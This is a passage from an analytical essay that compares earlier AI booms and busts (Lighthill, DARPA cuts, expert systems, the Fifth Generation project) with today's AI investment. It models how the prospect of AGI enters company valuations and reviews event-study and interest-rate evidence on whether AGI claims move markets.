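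ARPA generally gave its favoured American laboratories large sums without competitive review or specific deliverables. MIT received $2.2 million from the agency in 1963 for work on machine-aided cognition, according to Techopedia. The laboratories' leaders reportedly made extravagant promises. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as saying that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". Minsky denied saying it. Charles Rosen, whose robot featured in the article, said that much of the piece was rubbish but that it had brought his group a lot of notoriety.

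Congress made the American cuts for reasons not directly tied to such promises. Growth in federal science spending had slowed from about 1965. During the Vietnam War many politicians also worried that the military had too much influence over universities, and Congress required research funded by the Pentagon's 1970 budget to have direct military relevance. It passed a further restriction on ARPA in 1973. These rules would have hurt basic research in AI even if every prediction had come true. A colleague of Rosenblatt's at Cornell said in 1971 that Rosenblatt had lost most of his grants because of the first rule.

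DARPA also ended a programme on understanding continuous speech in the mid-1970s, and outsiders took this as a verdict on AI. Ron Ohlander, a DARPA official, gave a different account in *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), the transcript of a 1984 panel. He had not been there at the time, but colleagues had told him that the agency cut the programme to make room for new projects and that most of its AI work survived.

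### Was there a first AI winter?

Haigh argues that the winter of the 1970s never happened, at least for the field as a whole. He counted the members of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the American society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, when Lighthill's report appeared, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, supposedly the depths of the winter, it had grown to 3,500, a rate of roughly 23 per cent a year and slightly faster than before the report. The whole ACM grew by less than 50 per cent between 1969 and 1978, when one in eleven of its members belonged to SIGART.

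Haigh found a similar pattern in books, where the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common through the 1970s. An international AI conference in 1977 drew nearly 1,000 people. He suspects that memoirs have misled later writers. The people who lost the most funding worked at a few elite American laboratories, and they and their students wrote the field's early histories. Haigh said in an interview with the podcast network TWiT that those laboratories went through a funding "frost" while AI research spread to other universities and countries.

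Haigh's SIGART membership figures are good evidence that interest in AI did not fall, but weaker evidence about funding. A programmer could join for the price of a subscription, so membership could grow even while laboratories lost grants. Haigh has no comparable series for total funding, and he calls his count a first step. British AI researchers did lose support, whatever happened elsewhere.

If Haigh is right, there has been one clear boom and bust across much of the field, and one local case in Britain. Those are too few to conclude that today's boom will end in a winter because earlier ones did.

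### Expert systems and the Japanese threat

The clear case began around 1980 with expert systems, programs that tried to capture a specialist's knowledge in rules. Another of Haigh's columns, *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, explains how engineers built them. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed, say, a doctor who specialised in blood infections, and wrote down rules of the form "if the patient has these signs, suspect this bacterium". The engineer then ran the rules on test cases, traced each mistake back to the rule that caused it, and asked the doctor what to change. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford University, the best-known champion of expert systems, claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could equal an expert.

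The most famous commercial example was XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University designed for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). XCON turned a customer's order for one of DEC's large computers into an exact list of compatible parts. Its first version used 480 rules. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

That was the company's own figure, but the savings may well have been real. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems. Even at a generous $150,000 each per year, they would have cost about $9 million, far less than $40 million. But XCON was not representative of what other customers could expect. When an audience member at the 1984 panel asked for other successful systems, McDermott, one of the speakers, named several but admitted that he did not know how much money they saved.

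Investors backed expert-system companies before they knew whether the promises would hold. Peter Hart, who founded one, remembered that a new one seemed to appear every week. Feigenbaum co-founded three. Eve Phillips's *If It Works, It's Not AI* (1999) studies two start-ups from MIT, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., which sold expensive computers designed to run Lisp, the programming language most AI researchers used. But an analyst who followed the industry in the 1980s recalls in Software Memories' *AI memories* that the expert-system business never grew very large and received more attention than it deserved.

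Much of the money was public. In 1982 Japan's government started the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that could reason and converse in ordinary language. It eventually spent nearly ¥57 billion on the project. Feigenbaum campaigned to persuade Americans that Japan would overtake them in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles, and called for "a kind of space shuttle program" for knowledge systems. Britain responded to the Japanese plan with the Alvey programme, and the European Community with ESPRIT. In 1983 DARPA launched the Strategic Computing Initiative, which cost about $1 billion over ten years. Its managers sold it to Congress by promising direct military uses, including self-driving vehicles.

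This episode fits the commercial-interest argument better than anything from the 1950s or 1960s. Feigenbaum owned stakes in the industry for which he sought public money, and he promised more than the systems could deliver. Haigh judges his campaign hugely successful, though it is hard to say how much DARPA would have spent without him, since the Pentagon had its own reasons to want clever machines. Feigenbaum may also have been sincere. According to Haigh, he still maintains that a few hundred rules are enough, long after the market for such systems collapsed.

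### The warning of 1984

On a 1984 panel, Drew McDermott of Yale (not the McDermott who designed XCON) described a worst case in which self-driving vehicles failed, the Japanese gave up, every start-up went under and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. He said some people called this the "AI Winter", but that he did not think it likely. Popular accounts often say that Minsky and Roger Schank, an AI researcher also at Yale, warned of a coming winter that year, but the transcript shows that Minsky was not on the panel.

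Schank was more worried. He said large companies such as Exxon and Texas Instruments were setting up AI groups and staffing them with people who had read a book on the subject. He predicted that when the groups disappointed, the companies' presidents would complain to senior people at the Defense Department, and the research money would stop. He admitted that when a colleague had told him ten years earlier that he was promising too much, he had replied that he could do it all in ten years. He now doubted that he could do it in fifty. Schank had also started companies of his own, so he was profiting from the boom while he warned about it.

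The optimists' replies were similar to ones common today. John McDermott doubted that disappointed customers would walk away. He thought they would get something useful, if less than they had dreamed of, and would become better informed. Ohlander expected a shake-out among the companies but thought government funding would continue and probably increase. He saw no chance that DARPA would drop speech research again, as it had in the 1970s.

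Drew McDermott's unlikely scenario nearly happened. The market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987, as cheaper general-purpose computers became able to run the same software. Manufacturers had sold perhaps 7,000 Lisp machines. At the end of that year DARPA abandoned its self-driving vehicle, and in 1988 Strategic Computing cancelled new spending on AI. Japan's project ended in the early 1990s without meeting its original goals. By 2010, books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the peak.

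Customers turned away from expert systems largely because the systems were hard to maintain. A company that bought one to save on experts had to hire a new kind of expert to keep the rules up to date, and the boom had made those people expensive. Haigh contrasts this with relational databases, which went on sale in about the same years. They too began as a bold academic idea that people disagreed about the practicality of, and start-ups with university connections sold them. But ordinary firms could use them, and Oracle became one of the most successful companies in the world. Investors in 1983 could not have predicted which technology would succeed from how enthusiastic its promoters were.

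The bust also hurt people who had not made the promises. Ted Senator points out in *Implications for AI Research* that commercial potential drives AI booms, but the busts also cut research funding. Still, DARPA's speech recognition work went well, and the vehicle research it funded at Carnegie Mellon laid a foundation for later self-driving cars. In South Korea, AI funding and publications kept rising through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

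### Then and now

In *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, written in early 2025, Haigh lists the main differences between the AI of the late twentieth century and today's. Governments paid for most of the earlier work, while investors pay for most of it now. Few people outside laboratories used the earlier AI, and XCON's users all worked at a single company. Today the large technology companies use AI throughout their products, and more than a billion people use it.

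Revenue from customers can keep a company operating after its backers withdraw. A 1970s laboratory that depended on a single grant had to close or find another sponsor when the grant ended. Suppose an AI company today spends $30 billion a year, with $20 billion coming from customers and $10 billion from investors. If the investors stop, the company must cut its spending by a third, which would be painful but would leave a large business. But far more private savings are at risk now than in the 1980s, when taxpayers bore much of the loss.

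The technology has also done much better. Haigh himself says that surprises in AI began to be good ones in the 2010s. Neural networks mastered the board game Go and learned to predict the shapes of proteins, work that contributed to a Nobel prize in 2024. He was less impressed by chatbots. When he altered a famous probability puzzle in six small ways, ChatGPT confidently gave the answer to the original each time. He concluded that a technology so good at faking intelligence was unlikely to lead to the real thing. That judgement looks weaker now, given how well GPT-6 Astra did on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026.

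So the old failures are a poor guide to whether AI will eventually do what its makers promise, but a better guide to how wrong the dates can be, which matters a great deal to investors. Suppose an investor in 1957 had paid a fair price, based on Simon's ten-year forecast, for $100 that would arrive when a computer became chess champion. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, $100 in ten years is worth $38.55. The computer took forty years, and $100 in forty years is worth $2.21. The investor would have overpaid by a factor of about seventeen, even though Simon was right that it would happen.

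Feigenbaum used Japan much as today's AI companies use China, as a reason for the government to spend money and hurry. AI also relies again on a small number of backers. Haigh thinks this dependence was one reason the early field was so fragile, because a change of mind at ARPA could disrupt all the leading American laboratories at once. Frontier labs now have paying customers, but they still need a few hyperscalers and very large investors to pay for the next generation of data centres.

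## How does the prospect of AGI enter a company's valuation?

An investor can pay more for a company's shares because of AGI without expecting AGI to arrive. If AGI would make the company enormously profitable, even a small chance of it has value today, and that chance can be worth more than the company's existing business.

Because investors discount future profits, a company's valuation depends on when AGI is expected as well as how likely it is. At a rate of 12 per cent, $100 due in five years is worth $56.74 today, and $100 due in ten years is worth $32.20. The rate is high because investors want a better return from a risky company than from a government bond.

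### A company with two possible futures

Imagine a company that will either reach AGI in T years or never reach it. Its value today is

V = (1 − p) × B + p × A/(1+r)ᵀ

Here p is the chance of AGI, and B is what the ordinary business is worth today if AGI never comes. A is what the company would be worth to its shareholders on the day AGI arrived, and r is the discount rate.

Suppose a company's ordinary business is worth $0.3 trillion, the AGI payoff is $20 trillion and the discount rate is 12 per cent. If AGI is ten years away, the payoff is worth about $6.44 trillion today. With a 2 per cent chance of AGI, the company is worth 98 per cent of $0.3 trillion plus 2 per cent of $6.44 trillion, or about $0.42 trillion. With a 10 per cent chance, it is worth about $0.91 trillion. If the chance stays at 10 per cent but AGI is only five years away, the value rises to about $1.4 trillion. The table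 gives the company's value, in trillions of dollars, for these and some other beliefs.

| Chance of AGI | In 5 years | In 10 years | In 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| 10% | 1.40 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| 20% | 2.51 | 1.53 | 0.97 |

When the chance of AGI within ten years rises from 2 to 10 per cent, the company's value more than doubles, even though it has gained no customers. Its existing business would have to rise in value from $0.3 trillion to $0.8 trillion to add as much.

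The price can fall just as easily. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, told the Guardian in January 2026 that progress could hit an unforeseen wall and that this could cause a financial crash, though he thinks this unlikely (Milmo, *‘We could hit a wall’*). If news of such a wall cut the estimated chance of AGI from 10 per cent back to 2 per cent, the imaginary company would lose more than half its value, even if its customers kept paying as before.

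Real companies have many more than two possible futures. An investor can also easily count the same risk twice, for example by choosing a discount rate of 12 per cent because AGI might never come and then also multiplying the payoff by 10 per cent. But a more careful model would still depend heavily on p and T, which nobody can observe.

### Why an announcement could pay

Each percentage point that investors add to the probability of AGI in ten years adds about $61 billion to the imaginary company's value. An announcement could therefore be worth making even if most listeners give it little weight. The executive in the earlier example would nearly always say that AGI is near, whether or not it was. An investor who starts at 10 per cent should move only to about 10.5 per cent on hearing this, but that would raise the company's value by about $30 billion. If the executive unexpectedly kept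 quiet, the investor should drop to about 5 per cent, which would lower the company's value by almost $300 billion. Once investors expect such announcements, a chief executive has a strong reason to keep making them.

A higher valuation can benefit the owners even if they sell none of their own shares, because they give up less of the company when it raises money. If it raises $50 billion when investors value it at $420 billion, the new shareholders get almost 11 per cent of it. At $910 billion, they get about 5 per cent. This gives the owners a motive to talk about AGI, though only market data can show whether such talk increases real investors' valuations.

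### Who would keep the money?

The $20 trillion in the example is what the shareholders would receive, which could be far less than AGI is worth to the world. If four labs reached AGI together and split the payoff equally, each would get $5 trillion. With a 10 per cent chance of AGI in ten years, the company would then be worth $0.43 trillion instead of $0.91 trillion. If the labs also cut their prices to win customers, each might get much less than $5 trillion. If a lab's payoff fell below about $0.93 trillion, it would be worth less today than the ordinary business it replaces, and good news about AGI should lower the share price.

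Competition could come from cheap models as well as from other frontier labs. Alex Brunicki of the venture firm Backed VC said that companies building specialised systems on open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, could take business from Anthropic (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic wants investors to believe its 'total addressable market'*). Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported that some companies were already looking into cheaper models. ION Analytics describes a scenario in which most corporate customers switch to cheaper models, leaving Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in a price war over the few who still need the best models.

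Anthropic's customers could leave quite easily. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) points out that many pay by usage without a multi-year commitment, while Anthropic's own contracts for computing power run for years. Almost half of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which charge a fee and compete with it. Anthropic also said that 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of the year came from customers who broke its rules. Some outside experts think many of these customers were using its models' answers to train their own models, in which case some of Anthropic's revenue came from helping rivals catch up.

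On the other hand, Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, thinks some AI companies could protect their profits. In an August 2026 NYU Stern presentation, *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!*, he argues that customers will find it hard to leave a product built around their own confidential data. He also expects governments to want a share of those profits. In the futures where AI earns the most, many well-paid people also lose their jobs, and he thinks new AI fortunes will strengthen calls for wealth taxes and perhaps a special tax on AI income. A 50 per cent tax on the AGI payoff would cut the imaginary company's value from $0.91 trillion to $0.59 trillion. A government that considered AGI a weapon might take full control of it.

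A company can also limit what its shareholders receive. If it capped their returns at 100 times their investment, someone who put in $10 million could get at most $1 billion, however much AGI earned. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, describes a looser restraint. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and the long-term benefit of humanity. Trustees who are meant to have no financial stake choose most of its board. Shareholders therefore cannot assume the board would always choose the most profitable use of AGI.

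### The $30 trillion market

Companies that are about to sell shares often tell investors their total addressable market, the yearly revenue they would have if they won every customer they could conceivably serve. In August 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic was likely to give a figure of more than $30 trillion. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, had put its market at $28.5 trillion in its prospectus that May. According to Fortune (2026), $26.5 trillion of that was for AI, including $22.7 trillion for business applications. In 2019 the taxi company Uber claimed $6 trillion by counting the value of every mile people travel by private car or public transport. WeWork, which rents out office space, cited $3 trillion for a share sale it later abandoned (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic is expected to pitch investors a $30tn market opportunity*).

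By comparison, the 191 technology companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of American shares, had combined revenue of $2.4 trillion last year. Anthropic's $30 trillion figure is much larger because it reportedly counts all the work that AI models could do, much of which people do now. Fred Hickey, who writes an investment newsletter, called the claim absurd because the whole US economy produces only $32.5 trillion a year. That comparison is a little unfair because Anthropic also sells abroad. The world's output is about $120 trillion a year, and workers receive roughly half of it, so $30 trillion is about half of what they earn. To serve a market that large, an AI would have to do most of the world's office work, which is close to the definition of AGI.

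Even if AI could do all that work, it would not bring in $30 trillion, because machines that do a job cheaply also lower its price. A lawyer might charge $500 to review a contract. If an AI can do it for $5 of computing power and several companies offer the service, the price may fall to about $6, and the customer saves most of the $500. The SpaceX and Anthropic market estimates also add up to almost half of world output, but they seem to count much of the same work, which only one of the companies can be paid for.

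An addressable market is a rough estimate of how much revenue could be available, but it doesn't account for how likely the company is to win that revenue, when it would arrive, or how much of it shareholders would keep. Brunicki told Nolan that professional investors would treat Anthropic's figure as a kind of mission statement and make their own forecasts, while small investors were more likely to take it literally. If Brunicki is right, the figure would raise the share price most where small investors do much of the buying.

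Damodaran calls the addressable market a "gaming tool" for founders, venture capitalists and bankers. One alternative in his NYU Stern presentation is to start from the price and work out how much revenue would justify it. He used the $2 trillion valuation then rumoured for Anthropic and assumed a generous after-tax profit margin of 30 per cent and a discount rate of 10 per cent. Anthropic would then need yearly revenue of almost $1.2 trillion if the AI market matured in ten years, or almost $2 trillion if it took fifteen. The first figure is half the revenue of those 191 technology companies, though it looks easy to reach because it is only 4 per cent of $30 trillion. To reach $1.2 trillion from the $65 billion annual rate that Nolan reports for July 2026, Anthropic's revenue would have to grow by about 34 per cent a year for ten years.

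### Does the spending need AGI?

David Cahn, a partner at the venture firm Sequoia Capital, made the best-known case that AI investment depends on AGI. In *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina*, he wrote in October 2025 that "nothing short of AGI" could justify the investments then proposed for the coming decade. People were talking of data centres that would use 100 or even 250 gigawatts of power. He thought Microsoft and Amazon were increasingly betting on selling the AI that already existed. But Oracle, Meta and the data-centre company CoreWeave were committing fully, partly with borrowed money, and he could explain their spending only as a bet on AGI.

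Cahn compared the probability of AGI implied by the spending with the probability implied by scientists' reasoning, and thought the two were moving apart. The two-outcome model shows why the probability implied by spending is hard to work out. If the imaginary company sold for $2 trillion, its buyers would have to believe there was a 28 per cent chance of AGI in ten years. But if its ordinary business were worth $1.5 trillion, a 10 per cent chance would justify the same price. We therefore can't work out how likely investors think AGI is without first estimating how much ordinary AI products will earn.

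Benedict Evans, a technology analyst, thinks the data centres will earn a great deal. He told Milmo that people don't need to believe in AGI to think generative AI will transform advertising, search, software and social networks. He also said that spending on AI was not impossibly large, since the oil and gas industry spends $600 billion a year on extraction. This comparison shows that the world can afford the data centres, but not that they will make a profit.

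The better evidence for Evans's view comes from AI's customers. Nearly 2,000 of them pay Anthropic at least $1 million a year, according to Fried. Half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, pay it $100,000 a year, and spending on Anthropic made up less than 0.1 per cent of those companies' expenses in the third quarter of 2026. They could spend many times more on coding and office tools without anyone building AGI. Cahn has moved some way towards this view. In 2025 he thought that progress was tapering off. In *AI's $1.5T Question* (2026), he says that AI coding has made it clearer how data centres could pay for themselves, and he credits AI agents' new ability to do long tasks with speeding up investment in 2026.

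Cahn still thinks the required revenue is very large. Hyperscalers were expected to spend about $750 billion on data centres in 2026. Cahn doubles that to allow for the profit margins of the hyperscaler and the company selling the AI product, so customers would have to pay $1.5 trillion over the equipment's lifetime to justify one year's spending. An analyst whom Fried quotes says businesses outside China spend almost that much on software each year. If AI companies only took over those budgets, they would struggle to meet Cahn's requirement every year and still leave a profit for the rest of the software business. They probably also need some of the money that companies now spend on wages.

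That still doesn't require AGI. A machine that did a third of the world's programming and bookkeeping could earn a great deal and be useless at most other jobs. Cahn's claim is also hard to test while people disagree about what AGI is. *2026*, an article by other partners at his firm, Sequoia Capital, argued in January that AI agents already amounted to AGI. If they were right, AI had already met Cahn's condition, and investors still didn't know whether they would get their money back. His argument is stronger as a claim that the largest building plans need revenue from AI replacing a lot of paid work, not just from improving the software people use.

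### Why a company that doubts AGI might build anyway

Companies may also spend heavily because they fear their rivals. In Sequoia Capital's *The Game Theory of AI CapEx*, Cahn thinks a company with no competitors would wait for revenue and improve its designs before building more data centres, even if it knew AI would be as important as the internet. Microsoft, Amazon and Google can't wait, because each might lose cloud customers to the others, and whoever moves first gets the scarce land, power and labour.

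A game shows how the same fear could work with AGI. Two companies, North and South, each have a business worth $1,000 billion. Building data centres to prepare for AGI would cost each of them $40 billion more than the centres could earn from ordinary AI products. Both believe the attempt has only a 5 per cent chance of success. If it succeeds and only one company has built the data centres, that company takes the other's entire business. If both have built them, they compete away the gains and each keeps the business it had. The table shows each company's expected gain or loss, in billions of dollars.

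| | South builds | South waits |
|---|---|---|
| **North builds** | North −40, South −40 | North +10, South −50 |
| **North waits** | North −50, South +10 | North 0, South 0 |

If South waits, North does better by building, since a 5 per cent chance of winning $1,000 billion is worth $50 billion and costs $40 billion. If South builds, North still does better by building, because it loses $40 billion instead of an expected $50 billion. The same is true for South. In this prisoner's dilemma, both build, and each expects to end up $40 billion worse off than if both had waited.

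An exaggerated claim about AGI can greatly increase spending without convincing anybody that AGI is near. In this game, each company builds only if it puts the chance of AGI above 4 per cent, so a claim that raised both companies' estimates from 3 to 5 per cent would start a race that both expected to lose money on.

The result depends on the latecomer losing its whole business. If North could catch up by copying South's methods or using an open-weight model, it might lose only half its business, and waiting would cost it an expected $25 billion. Building would then be a mistake whatever South did. So cheap, similar models would reduce both the profits from AGI and the reason to race for it. An investor who expects one company to take the whole market can't also assume that every company in the race will win.

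Real companies seem to feel some of this pressure. Damodaran thinks hyperscalers invested in AI partly because they believed in it and partly because they feared missing out. Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not get AI to improve itself, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Meta's spending is harder to explain this way, because it has no cloud customers to defend. Evans (2026) noted in his newsletter that Meta planned to spend $125 billion to $145 billion in 2026, well over half of its expected revenue. It may be protecting its advertising business, or it may be one of the companies actually betting on AGI.

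## Do claims about AGI move share prices and funding?

No published study has isolated the effect of AGI claims on share prices. Researchers have instead measured how share prices moved when firms added ".com" to their names, mentioned ChatGPT in official filings or released new AI models. Their results suggest that words alone can move prices, sometimes a lot. But news of better AI can also push AI shares down.

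The usual method is an event study, which tests whether prices moved unusually in the days around a piece of news. Researchers first use past prices to estimate how a share normally moves with the market. Suppose Nvidia usually rises 1.8 per cent when the market rises 1 per cent. If it rises 4 per cent on the day of an announcement and the market rises 1 per cent, the unexplained 2.2 per cent is its "abnormal return". Researchers then compare this with the share's ordinary variation. If Nvidia's daily abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 2 per cent, it would move at least this much, up or down, on about 27 per cent of ordinary days. Because one event therefore proves little, researchers average over many.

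Jensen Huang's declaration of AGI in September 2026 would be a poor subject for such a study. He posted it on the Sunday before Labor Day, so American investors could not trade on it until Tuesday. By then they'd also had five days to consider GPT-6 Astra. The post also contained news about chip sales. Huang had made the same claim in March, and prices respond to surprises, so a claim that investors expect may not move prices, even if years of such claims have raised them.

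News of a model often leaks too. The evaluation group METR, for example, had a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a week before the public did. If traders hear about a model early, much of the price change happens before the official release date.

Funding is even harder to study. Many labs had no listed shares until 2026, so outsiders could see a lab's valuation only when it raised money. A lab might talk about AGI, release several models and sign up thousands of customers between two funding rounds. The economist Basil Halperin said in the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) that Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold in the previous year. Growth like that could explain a much higher valuation without any talk of AGI.

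### Names, filings and products

The best evidence that words can move share prices comes from the dot-com boom. *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau, 2001) studied companies that announced a change to an internet-style name. Their shares earned abnormal returns of about 74 per cent over the ten days around the announcement. In a flat market, that would have raised the value of a $100 million company to roughly $174 million.

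The gains after a name change were about the same for firms that had little to do with the internet, so real plans to move business online are unlikely to explain most of them. Cooper and colleagues also found no sign that the gains faded after the announcement. This shows that investors in a boom will sometimes pay more for a stock because of its name, but not that they will do so because of claims about AGI, particularly from a company like Nvidia, whose sales and orders they follow closely.

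*A trillion dollars race*, by Pietrzak, is the nearest equivalent from the AI boom. It is an event study of American companies that mentioned ChatGPT in filings with the securities regulator between January and May 2023. The filings came with statistically significant abnormal returns. Technology companies consistently benefited, while financial and energy companies faced greater risks, so mentioning ChatGPT was not enough to lift every share. The study cannot fully separate the effect of the mention from the effect of the underlying business, because a technology company that mentions ChatGPT may also be describing a product built on it, and its filing may contain other news.

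In *Generative AI and Firm Values*, Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023) measured how a product release, the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, affected share prices. They used an OpenAI model to classify 19,265 work tasks by whether tools like ChatGPT could at least halve the time each took without lowering its quality. They then used millions of online employee profiles to estimate how much of each company's work could be sped up this way. In the two weeks after the release, shares in the fifth of companies with the most such work outperformed those in the fifth with the least by about 0.4 per cent a day. In a revised version, they put the total difference over the two weeks at 5 per cent.

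The companies that gained were mostly potential users of AI. Investors could try ChatGPT and see that it might save a publisher money, whatever they believed about AGI. The result is evidence that useful AI products affect share prices, though it rests on a single release.

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) compares the shares that had been most sensitive to AI over the previous 13 weeks with those that had been least sensitive. Around 29 model releases from leading developers, the most sensitive shares did about 1.1 per cent better over three days, after adjusting for the market. Around 36 releases from other developers, the gap was only about 0.3 per cent. Every developer praises its own model, so the difference suggests that praise alone has little effect on share prices. But the leading developers also attract more attention and make bolder claims, so some of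 the 1.1 per cent could still be due to those claims.

### The interest-rate test

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, propose looking at the real interest rate, which is the return on a loan after inflation, instead of shares. They argue that this rate should rise sharply if investors expect AI to cause either explosive economic growth or human extinction.

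Imagine someone who spends $50,000 this year and expects to be far richer next year. An extra $1,000 would be worth more to her now than it will be then, so she has less reason to save. If she expects to be dead next year, she also has less reason to save. When many people save less, borrowers must offer a higher rate to get their money. In a simple version of the model, in which an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who spends twice as much, the rate r is given by

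1 + r = (1 + g) / (b × s)

In this formula, g is the growth in people's spending, b is how much they value next year compared with this one, and s is their chance of surviving the year. With growth of 2 per cent, b at 0.99 and no risk of extinction, the real rate is about 3 per cent. Growth of 30 per cent, which Chow and his colleagues use as their benchmark for AI that transforms the economy, would raise the rate to about 31 per cent. Growth of 2 per cent with a 10 per cent risk of extinction within the year would raise it to about 14 per cent.

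Share prices are a worse guide than real interest rates to whether investors expect AGI. Extinction would make shares worthless, while faster growth could raise companies' profits but would also raise the rate at which investors discount them. Chow and colleagues support their case for using interest rates with data from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, where higher long-term real rates tended to come before faster growth.

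Real rates have risen since then. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) gave the American 30-year real rate as 1.6 per cent in May 2023 and treated low rates as evidence against AGI in the next 20 years. By 31 March 2026 the 30-year rate was 2.75 per cent. Halperin said this was the highest in 20 or 25 years, but far below what it would be if investors shared San Francisco's beliefs about AI. In August the government sold 30-year inflation-linked bonds at a real yield of 2.973 per cent, according to TipsWatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026). Lange's *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (2026) reported a ten-year real yield of 2.95 per cent in early December.

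Given these rates, bond investors are probably not confident that explosive growth is coming soon, but they could still think it possible. Suppose lenders see a 10 per cent chance that AGI will have either killed them or made them so rich that a payment in 30 years would be worthless to them. They should pay about 10 per cent less for a bond that makes that payment, which raises its annual yield by only about 0.4 percentage points. In the earlier example, a 10 per cent chance of AGI in ten years' time tripled the imaginary AI company's value. So a 10 per cent chance of AGI could account for most of an AI company's share price while barely affecting the bond market.

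If AGI explained the whole rise in the 30-year rate from 1.6 to 2.973 per cent, and lenders had put the chance of AGI at zero in 2023, they would now have to put it at about one in three. But there are several more ordinary explanations. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) points to big jumps after President Trump's "Liberation Day" tariffs and after the start of the war between the United States and Iran. TipsWatch mainly blames inflation. The ordinary ten-year yield rose by 0.51 percentage points between late February and late May, and PIMCO's *AI Financing Needs Do Not Override Cyclical Drivers of Yield* (2026) attributes 0.38 points of that rise to changed expectations about the central bank's interest rates.

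AI companies may also have raised interest rates by borrowing. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, reported that real yields had climbed as AI companies and governments sold more bonds. If Meta borrows $27 billion for data centres, it competes with other borrowers for savings. Rates could therefore rise because of the AI boom without showing that investors expect AGI.

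### Objections to the test

Even economists who take AGI seriously disagree about whether it should raise or lower interest rates. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) presents a model in which people want to build up wealth before AI arrives because their wealth will determine how much of the AI's labour they control. In this model, expecting AI pushes one-year interest rates to between 10 and 16 per cent. But in 2026 Maresca published another model in which AGI could lower rates. If the gains go to shareholders, other people may expect to become poorer and save more in safe bonds.

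Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth might bring goods that do not exist yet, rather than just more of what people already buy. Someone who expects a drug in 2040 that adds twenty healthy years to her life has a good reason to save for it, however rich she expects to be. This weakens the link between growth and interest rates, although it does less to explain why people would save for a future they do not expect to live to see.

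Investors may also be wrong. When Chow and colleagues first published the argument in January 2023, they said low interest rates meant either that transformative AI was unlikely for 30 to 50 years or that markets were badly underestimating it. The test is therefore better evidence of what investors believe than of when AGI will come, but their beliefs are what matter for the question of hype. If AI executives have been trying to convince the whole financial world that explosive economic growth is imminent, they have not succeeded.

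Claims of imminent AGI may have convinced the heads of the largest technology companies. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, note that the five largest American technology companies spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025 and were expected to spend about twice that in 2026. They say the companies risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match. The heads of these companies may therefore be much more optimistic than bond investors, but fear of rivals could also explain much of the spending.

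### Bond yields around model releases

Interest rates depend on wars, inflation and much else. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, tried to reduce the influence of these other factors by looking at how rates changed around particular dates. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

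They sorted the dates using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier near 17 of the release dates and later near the other 13. Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities. The falls came mainly around the 17 releases that made forecasters expect AGI sooner, and yields stayed lower for about six weeks. If investors expected AGI to bring explosive growth, yields should have risen when a release made AGI seem closer.

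To test whether this could be luck, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis with 5,000 sets of random dates. After allowing for the many bonds they tested, they found about a 4 per cent probability that so large a movement would occur by chance in a window of 15 trading days on either side of each release. With 30 days on either side, the probability was about 13 per cent, which is not strong evidence. More than half of the releases came in 2025, so many of the windows overlap. Yields also began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the releases, which could mean that news leaked or something else caused the fall.

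In the simplest model, investors responded to each release by lowering their forecast of annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to nearly 1.5 points, which seems far too much. Another explanation is that AI makes wealthy people wealthier, and they put much of their gains into safe bonds. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* suggests instead that AI could improve the government's finances and so make its debt safer. But Andrews and Farboodi found little change in the cost of insuring that debt against default, which counts against this explanation.

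Investors seem to have reacted to something about these releases. This is not evidence that they reacted to claims about AGI, because a release gives them a model to test, a price list and a lot of publicity. Nvidia's shares and the S&P 500 moved little over the same periods. This does not contradict the gains in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, which compares groups of shares over a few days, but it weakens the argument that every new model inflates the whole market.

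### DeepSeek and the price of cheap AI

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a capable model that anyone could download. Nvidia lost 17 per cent of its value in one day. This suggests that investors did not value Nvidia mainly by how soon they expected AGI, because a powerful model that costs less to train should, if anything, bring AGI closer.

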